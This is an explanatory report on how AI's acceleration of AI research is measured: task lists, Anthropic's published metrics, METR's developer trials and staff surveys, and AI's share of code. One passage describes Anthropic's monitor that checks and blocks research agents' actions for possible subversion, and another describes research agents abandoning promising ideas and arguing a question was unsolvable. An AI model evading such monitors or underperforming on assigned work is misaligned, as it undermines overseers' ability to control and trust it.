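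The first version of Epoch AI's task list has over sixty tasks in six categories. One category, "running things", covers monitoring training runs, keeping the chips working, and keeping the service for customers reliable. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times. It also divided work that takes judgment more finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training method, because people disagree most about when AI will be able to do such work.

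Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly leads, and at 3 it does large parts under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it works with little or no human involvement.

If companies used the list in the model cards they publish with new models, readers could compare the companies task by task and might learn, for example, that AI leads the monitoring of training runs at one and only assists with it at another. Surveys of staff at both companies could cover uplift on the same tasks, and the companies could sort their logs of internal AI use into the same categories.

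Comparing overall percentages between companies would be harder. If AI leads 15 of 60 tasks, or 25 percent of the list, those tasks might take up 5 percent of researchers' time at one company and 40 percent at another. A simple count can also hide a bottleneck. If setting the direction of research were the only task left to people, automating it would barely change the percentage but could speed up research enormously.

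Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective and that the list will need updating. Some tasks may disappear. For example, AI systems might not need to write memos for one another. Future AI might also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list based on human work would miss.

### What companies publish

Laboratories already publish some of the proposed metrics. Chan and colleagues note that the large laboratories commonly report benchmark results and that several companies publish misalignment tests. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 also included a staff survey on whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

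In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. The company measures the first of these with an index built on Epoch AI's scale. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, according to this index.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the oversight figures. An automatic monitor checks every action by the company's research and engineering agents before it takes effect. In August it analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people. These figures relate to subversion incidents, but a blocked action may be an innocent mistake.

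Anthropic also reported that safety work received about 6 percent of its AI research compute in one week of July, and about 12 percent of the compute for research driven by AI. The company considers these estimates conservative and says some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The formulas in the previous section need a breakdown of compute between experiments, training and agents, which these percentages don't provide. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute for internal coding models also gives only part of that breakdown.

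Anthropic's three measurements do not include researchers' time or the capital share. Google and Anthropic both publish the share of code that AI writes, but neither Chan and colleagues nor Toner and colleagues list it.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Toner and colleagues observe that companies often have little incentive to spend much on collecting this information. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with data that companies already have. Finance departments know what compute costs, personnel departments know how many researchers there are, and a staff survey needs little more than good questions. Experiments that compare AI with people cost far more, as do systems for tracing defects and detecting subversion. Outside groups could reduce the burden by designing surveys and building time-tracking software.

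Trade secrecy is a harder problem. A breakdown of compute could reveal to competitors what a company is working on, and many laboratories stopped disclosing even the compute for their main training runs in 2024. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the most sensitive metrics only to governments or auditors, or publishing totals for the whole industry. But with only three companies, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the combined figure of the other two. Totals could also hide a sharp acceleration at one company, a danger that Toner and colleagues describe.

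Toner and colleagues suggest that companies give details to the government and a more general account to the public. They warn that strict legal requirements could backfire, because companies already share some information informally and might let their lawyers decide what to share if the law required disclosure. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is another compromise. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose when its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

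Even an accurate metric can become less useful once a company has a reason to raise or lower it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A company looking for investors may want to seem highly automated, while one that fears regulation may want to seem less so. A company close to a safety threshold also has a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible estimates. For example, OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold for models that help as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

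A company could easily manipulate some metrics without lying. It could require human approval for every major action but let staff approve each one without reading it. It could also move the cost of research agents into a product budget, which would lower the capital share.

Chan and colleagues propose that independent groups check companies' figures, as they already do for benchmarks, or collect the data themselves with standard methods. Using several metrics should also make manipulation harder, since a company that moved its AI agents' costs to another budget wouldn't change how its researchers spend their time. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them monitor metrics like the ones it published.

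Outside evaluators can catch false figures and misleading categories more easily than they can stop a company from treating a metric as a target. If Anthropic wanted to raise the share of its compute that goes to safety from 6 percent to 10 percent, it could run larger safety experiments that taught it little. An evaluator could confirm the increase without knowing whether safety research had improved.

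## Controlled experiments with developers and tests on research tasks

One proposed metric compares people working with AI to people working without it. Experimenters can make the comparison fair by randomly choosing which tasks people do with AI. The two groups of tasks should then be about equally hard on average, so if one group takes longer, AI is the likely reason. METR ran such a trial in the first half of 2025, and the result contradicted both the experts' forecasts and the participants' own impressions.

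### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their own working time.

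In METR's trial, developers had to define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, so extra code didn't count as extra output. Earlier workplace studies had counted lines of code or code submissions and found gains of 14 to 51 percent.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2 to 39 percent. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' forecasts.

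| Forecast or result | Change in time per task with AI | Equivalent task speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

The 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts had a detailed description of the trial, and METR offered them money for accurate forecasts. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they wrongly expected AI to speed them up, and still believed it had after doing the tasks. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so a loss of 23 minutes on a two-hour task was easy to miss. People answering staff surveys also lack this comparison.

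### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have kept using it where it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and old, averaging over a million lines of code, and the tools did worse on such projects. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about each project's practices. Finally, its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

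Screen recordings are consistent with this. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also wrote instructions, checked and cleaned up the output (9 percent of their time) and waited for answers (4 percent).

Becker and colleagues could not determine whether the developers were slower because they used the tools poorly. Only 44 percent had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They also could not determine whether developers took on larger versions of the same task when they had AI, or accepted a slower pace because the work felt easier. They regard the whole analysis of causes as suggestive because the study had only 16 participants.

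*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an outside reanalysis, estimates how much the result might differ for other developers. It assumes that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, repeat trials could plausibly find that developers using AI take anywhere from 55 percent less time to 193 percent more, which is almost three times as long. Most of the width of this range comes from the assumption, but a single trial gives little other basis for estimating the variation.

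An engineer who maintains an AI laboratory's main training software is in much the same position as the developers in METR's trial, but a researcher who writes a small program from scratch for one experiment is not. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects. They also expected more reliable AI to speed up even experienced developers on large projects. The trial is good evidence that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed down these developers on these tasks, but it provides very little evidence about AI research in late 2026.

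### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied over 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

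The returning developers went from taking 19 percent more time with AI to taking 18 percent less, apparently a large change in under a year. But METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the change, because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some developers refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of the participants said they had withheld tasks. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand.

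A trial misses the largest gains when developers withhold the tasks they least want to do without AI. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to one hour each, which saves 30 percent of her total time. If she withholds two of those four from the trial, the measured saving falls to 19 percent, and if she withholds all four, it falls to zero.

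METR made the problem worse by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Other problems could push the estimate in either direction. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some reported that the quality of their work differed with and without AI.

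METR (2026) thinks the estimates are probably too low, and that AI was probably speeding up developers more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier. It is unclear how much too low the estimates are. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis by an outside author, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers and arrived at a speed-up of 20 percent. Although the reanalysis deliberately used assumptions that favor a high figure, its result is far below the severalfold gains that many laboratory employees report. The trial's developers and the laboratory employees are different people doing different work, so both figures could be right, but the trial does not support the larger ones.

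Developers with AI also take on different work, such as Cadillac tasks. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR shows that uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value can therefore differ widely. A trial that fixes the tasks in advance measures only the time saved on those tasks.

### A trial in which everyone has AI

METR considered several new designs, each with a drawback. It could assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, so that nobody could withhold individual tasks, but even more people would then refuse to join. It could give everyone the same task, which would stop developers from choosing tasks selectively but would be less realistic than having them do their own work. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade people to work without AI for a while.

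METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) reports a pilot of the same-task design. METR randomly assigned participants to work with one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

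Everyone had AI, so nobody had a reason to refuse to take part. But the 1.8 is Fable 5's speedup over Opus 4.6, so it can't be compared with the 0.84 from the first trial, which compared working with AI to working without it. METR could make the results comparable by also measuring how much Opus 4.6 speeds people up compared with no AI. If it made them twice as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. METR would have to find people willing to do the task without AI, but asking for eight paid hours is easier than asking people to give up AI for half of their normal work.

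### AI alone on tasks with a fixed target

Testers can avoid the problems with human participants by giving AI the whole task. Anthropic has run one such test on every new model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

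The comparison between models is useful because they all started from the same code, but the 52-fold speedup is less informative on its own. As Anthropic points out, it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and it doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast. The human figure is for less than a day's work, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a week.

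Anthropic also gave a group of agents a longer project in AI safety, which was to work out how to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one. The score was the share of the possible improvement they achieved, from 0 percent for a model no better than its weak supervisor to 100 percent for one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments themselves, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which seriously limits its use for improving them.

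### Choosing the next step

In the test of research judgment mentioned in the previous section, Claude models' win rate against researchers rose from 51 percent to Mythos Preview's 64 percent. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone off course. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

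The researcher was already known to have chosen badly at these moments. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' proposals beat the researcher's choice only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers chose badly at one moment in five, Mythos Preview would beat them at about 29 percent of all moments, so letting it make every decision would probably make the research worse.

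It could still be valuable as an adviser if researchers could recognize its better suggestions, but the test doesn't measure whether they can. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either figure alone, although with 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points.

### Research without a fixed target

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no score to improve. Conferences had already accepted a few papers by AI systems, but a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and peer review is partly random. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

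Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table have changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional credit for experiments.

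Both papers clearly failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it began to argue that no good detector could exist, instead of looking for a better one.

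AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, often for the same reasons that the human graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, Kirgis and colleagues collected predictions from twelve of their coauthors. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30 percent, which fits the result reasonably well. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, and that didn't happen.

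After some early trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues also gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to improve the agents by revising their instructions and tools. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to solve the main problems. When they reran one of the two questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw mostly the same failures, but this agent spent too much rather than too little, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

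Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches. Some of the study's core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. No human team attempted the questions in six days, so the test doesn't compare people and AI under equal conditions. More time might not have helped the agents much, since they left much of their budget unused.

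Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If METR's participants used that limited version, their 1.8-fold speed-up may understate what Anthropic's own staff gain. Early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, another test of whether AI can automate AI research, is consistent with the two rejections. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) sums up that evidence as "No".

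### From test scores to researcher uplift

Mythos Preview's score on the training-code test is 13 times the human's, but the score measures how fast the code runs, not how much a researcher gets done. If a researcher spends 2 hours of her 40-hour week making code run faster and Claude takes over all of that work, Amdahl's law gives an uplift of 40/38, or about 1.05. Faster code could also let her run more experiments on the same chips, which might be worth more than the two hours saved. But laboratories have presumably tuned their real training code for years, so it offers much smaller gains than the test.

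A test also leaves out the work of setting it up. Anthropic's staff chose the goal and wrote the correctness checks before Claude started. In ordinary research, deciding what to measure can be most of the work, and someone has to check whether an improvement on a small model will hold on a large one. The agents' 97 percent result in the safety project did not hold on a large model.

AI could still speed up research substantially despite the two rejected papers, because the agents failed at judgment but succeeded at engineering. If engineering takes up half of a project and a researcher can leave all of it to an agent, her uplift could be about 2, even if the agent would write a bad paper on its own. Checking the agent's work would reduce the gain.

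How much these tests show about AI progress depends on what drives that progress. Anthropic argues that major breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, tasks with a fixed target cover much of the work that matters, and the jump from 3 to 52 is an important sign. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. The agents they tested dropped promising ideas because of weak tests. Even incremental work requires deciding which small experiments to trust, so a laboratory that made the same mistake would lose good improvements, however quickly it could code them.

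### Saturation

Many older tests can no longer track progress because the best models score near the top. On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, scores rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years. CORE-Bench tests whether AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Scores often level off below 100 percent because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key.

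A saturated test makes progress look slower than it is. A model that goes from 20 to 60 percent has clearly improved, but once a model scores 95 percent, the next one can gain at most 5 points, however much better it is. The training-code test avoids this problem because it has no fixed maximum score, but the hardware still limits how fast the code can run. As models approach that limit, further improvements in ability will produce smaller gains in the score.

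Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled METR's November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Evaluators have responded to this difficulty with harder tasks. METR (2026) used five tasks to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR had access to the model for ten working days, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR approved the final text.

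Tasks from real work are harder to saturate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organization expects of its employees, even though two of them had the highest scores on its capability index. Epoch AI studies AI but doesn't build frontier models, so its tasks are only a rough guide to what researchers at a frontier laboratory do.

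Tests like these are small because they need expert graders. Kirgis and colleagues evaluated only two papers because each needed a specialist and days of reviewing. If a newer model got one of two papers accepted next year, the result could be due to better judgment or an easier question.

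## Staff surveys of productivity

Laboratories can also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. A survey costs far less than a trial or a panel of expert graders, and staff have often worked with models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic has published or shared several such surveys since late 2025, and the headline figure has risen from 2 to about 12.

### Anthropic's results

| Date | Model | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
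|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Productivity gain from using the model | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Productivity gain from using the model | Median 2x, mean 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Output compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway | About 4x |
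| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Staff in informal polls | Productivity compared with having no AI | About 6x |
| October 2026 | Best internal model | Users of that model, in informal polls | Productivity compared with having no AI | About 12x |

The figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from system cards, the technical documents Anthropic publishes with its models. Anthropic described the March poll in *When AI builds itself*. The two latest figures come from Slack polls that METR saw while assessing Anthropic. The Indian Express reports an average of about 12 and says this was double the figure for Mythos 5, so the 6 in the table is half of 12. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff estimated gains of up to 12 times. If 12 was the maximum, the typical answer was lower.

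Reading the table as a trend is risky because the respondents changed from heavy users to research staff in general, and then to users of one internal model, who may be the people it helps most. The small surveys are also noisy. Opus 4.6 got a lower mean estimate than Opus 4.5, although it was the newer and more capable model. Without the highest of the 16 responses, the mean for Opus 4.6 would have been about 2.2 instead of 2.5.

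Sources differ on which kind of average the March figure is. Anthropic calls it a median, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calls it a geometric mean, which gives very high answers less weight than an ordinary mean does. The doubling between Mythos 5 and the October model is probably the best comparison in the table, because both figures come from informal polls taken a few months apart.

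### Three true answers from one person

Suppose a researcher has 30 hours a week for research. Without AI, she would spend all of them on one batch of experiments. With AI, the batch takes 10 hours, and by then she has used up her share of the chips. She spends the other 20 hours on extras, such as better charts of old results and a tool for browsing them. The extras would have taken her 270 hours by hand, and she thinks they are worth half as much as the experiments.

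| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much longer would this week's work have taken without AI? | 300 hours instead of 30 | 10x |
| How much faster did you do the work you would have done anyway? | 10 hours instead of 30 | 3x |
| How much more valuable was your work this week? | 1.5 batches' worth instead of 1 | 1.5x |

All three answers are true. The first is high because it counts the extras at 270 hours, which she would never have spent on them. The second would match her gain in value only if she could fill the remaining 20 hours with work as good as the experiments, and she doesn't have the chips for that. The third is closest to researcher uplift. If a survey asks only how much more productive she is, she could give any of the three.

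A little extra work can inflate the first kind of answer. METR describes an academic who can now build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If she spends a tenth of her week on it, her speed-up for the whole week is 3.9, even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of her work.

METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys count this way, using the tasks they do now instead of those they would have done without AI. To prevent this, the March poll asked about projects that staff would have worked on even without AI. That wording should exclude the website, but it may not exclude a new tool built for an existing project.

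### METR's survey of technical workers

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median answer was 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value. METR found the respondents mainly through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, so they are not a sample of laboratory staff.

Respondents answered three questions about AI's current effect on the value of their work: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months should also say that she would have produced half the value in one, so the questions about months and fractions should give about the same multiple, but METR found a meaningful gap between them. An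 estimate of 2 could therefore easily have been 1.5 if the question had been worded differently.

METR doubted several of the highest answers. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was somewhat suspicious of two others because they described AI doing more for them than it thought agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this had increased the quantity of the output more than its value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

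METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They know how far the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged the effect of AI. They may have corrected their estimates for this error, they may have overcorrected, or AI may have fewer uses in their work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean that the other groups' estimates are too high.

Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. METR also asked how much people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29 percent of their salary. This is consistent with AI substantially raising the value of their work, but METR treats it as weak evidence because employers would bear most of the loss if the tools were taken away, and some respondents offered more than their estimated wage.

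### METR's review of Anthropic's risk survey

Anthropic also asked the 16 staff who estimated their gains from Opus 4.6 whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Most of the company's tests of AI autonomy had saturated, so its February 2026 Risk Report relied mainly on this survey. The report argued that if Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job, there was very little risk that it or a weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

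METR reviewed the argument in March and April 2026 and concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* grades each objection by severity, and the most serious one about the survey's design concerns the answer options. The lowest estimate staff could give was that replacement was unlikely, with a chance below 50 percent. The survey therefore could not distinguish sixteen people who all thought the chance was 40 percent from sixteen who thought it was zero, a distinction needed to support the report's claim that the risk is very low.

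METR also doubted that staff could answer the question accurately, because the developers in its trial had badly misjudged their own speed. It was especially skeptical of asking people to estimate the most a model could achieve with better software when they hadn't spent much time with the model. METR rated this problem significant too.

METR was less concerned about the survey's framing. The title referred to ASL-4, one of the levels in Anthropic's safety policy, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached that level. A table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might have nudged people towards describing the model as less capable. It also rated the sample size a minor problem because, although 16 responses are weak evidence, more responses wouldn't have fixed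 the answer options.

Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an option above the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that following up only with people whose answers implied danger could bias the results, although the summaries it received gave no sign of strong pressure.

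Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR criticized Anthropic for counting this as a no. METR removed the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR had two significant objections to Anthropic's wider argument. The first was that Anthropic had assumed, without making a case for it, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. The second was that Anthropic had overlooked that progress could speed up enormously without full automation, for example if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction.

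METR recommended several changes to the survey:

- an option such as "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 1 percent, or a blank in which staff could write any percentage
- more respondents, with a description of what access each had to the model and for how long
- neutral wording that doesn't present the survey as a way to rule something out

It also suggested tracking evidence that could give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs.

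Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. But by then the public had been using the model for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research. METR's own tests also suggested that the model couldn't do this. Anthropic had privately shared further evidence, including benchmark results and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found reassuring but not sufficient. The pilot's terms allowed Anthropic to veto the review, but the company published it without redactions.

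It may already be getting harder to say flatly that AI cannot replace researchers. Todd reports that in a later survey of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

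### From personal gains to the company's pace

Anthropic thought the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Todd cites a much lower estimate, about 1.6, by Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt's figure is how many times faster staff would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be as well off without AI as it is with it. This is a more demanding definition than how much faster staff work on a familiar kind of project.

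The overconfidence METR measured in 2025 isn't large enough to explain this difference. Developers in that trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce Anthropic's figures from 4 to 2.7 and from 12 to 8. A skeptic who thinks the March figure should have been 1.6 has to assume that laboratory staff are worse judges than those developers or were answering a different question. Both are possible. The developers were estimating a modest change soon after doing the work, while Anthropic's staff have to imagine working without tools they now use constantly.

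In February 2026, the month of the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models were giving a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. That is much lower than the survey's median of 2x, but the two figures are compatible if he meant the company's overall progress, since faster researchers still have to share chips and wait for one another.

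Anthropic's view of what the March figure meant for the company's progress is harder to reconcile with later evidence. The system card for Mythos Preview stated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times the March figure. The simple formulas discussed earlier require only 3.5x to 8x. By October the reported uplift had tripled, and METR judged that the pace of progress had about doubled, mostly because of AI. Anthropic may have overestimated the uplift needed, or its staff's answers may not have measured the quantity used in its calculation.

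According to Infobae, METR considered the Slack answers very weak evidence of acceleration because staff put little effort into them and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. Suppose a new model takes six months of work by one team and then six months by another. If AI makes the first team 8 times as fast and the second twice as fast, the average uplift is 5 times, but the model takes 3.75 months instead of 12, so the company is only 3.2 times as fast.

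### What surveys can track

Changes in uplift over time are easier to measure than the level of uplift, provided the question stays the same. If staff always overstate their uplift by half, they will report true values of 2 and 4 as 3 and 6, which still shows the doubling. This fails if the error grows as people forget what working without AI was like. METR asked its respondents about three dates with the same wording, and the median value gain was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. But they answered for all three at once, so the 2025 figure relies on memory and the 2027 figure is a forecast. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would also let it compare their forecasts with their later reports.

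Comparing teams could show where AI helps most. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a list of the evidence METR saw at Anthropic, which includes surveys of uplift by team. In the example of the two teams, managers would have learned far more from such surveys than from the average of 5, because the second team takes up 80 percent of the remaining time. METR also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the staff they know, since these observers may be less biased than people judging their own work.

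Staff are probably most reliable when they describe what now takes longest. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck because AI produces so much code, and that employees have more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. An engineer can report that she waited three days for a review without having to imagine working without AI, and the company can check her answer against its records.

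METR has also suggested giving the salary question real consequences. Respondents would say how much money they would accept to lose their AI tools for a month, and some would then lose access. This would give respondents a reason to answer carefully and let the company see how those researchers worked without AI.

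## Counts of code and other output

Companies can count code from their own records, so they don't need to ask anyone to imagine working without AI. The measures they publish are the share of code that AI writes and the amount of code each person adds.

### The share of code that AI writes

| Company | Date | AI's share | Code counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | Over 25% | New code |
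| Google | Fall 2025 | 50% | New code |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Lines merged into the codebase |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged into the codebase |

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives all three Google figures. According to a 2024 statement by chief executive Sundar Pichai, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*, they refer to code that AI generates and engineers then review and accept. The statement does not specify how Google counts a line that an engineer accepts and then rewrites, or whether completing a half-typed line counts the same as writing a whole file.

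Anthropic counts the lines merged into its production code that it can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Anthropic considers the 80 percent figure for production code conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's lines and other software generates part of the rest. The amount of code supports this. Contributors now merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so the 20 percent not traced to Claude would be 1.6 times the total they merged then. People who mostly direct agents are unlikely to be typing more code than they did before.

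Like any automation share, these figures don't measure speed. If AI's share of new code rises from zero to 75 percent, total output could have quadrupled, if people still write as much code as before, or stayed the same, if they write a quarter as much. When AI was helping to generate 30 percent of its new code, Google estimated that AI had raised engineering velocity by only 10 percent, even counting its help with review and testing. Google has since reported finishing one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier, but that is the task speed-up for a single job, which the company chose to publicize.

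### What eight times as much code implies

The number of lines of code merged per Anthropic contributor was flat from 2021 to 2024. It reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic describes the last figure as the output of its typical engineer, but it is an average over everyone who had contributed code in the past twelve months, so a few people running many agents could account for much of the rise.

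In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa calculates the researcher uplift that an eightfold rise implies. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, that AI speeds up only coding, and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. He also assumes that coding took half of their time before AI, roughly the median answer when he asks people what seems reasonable.

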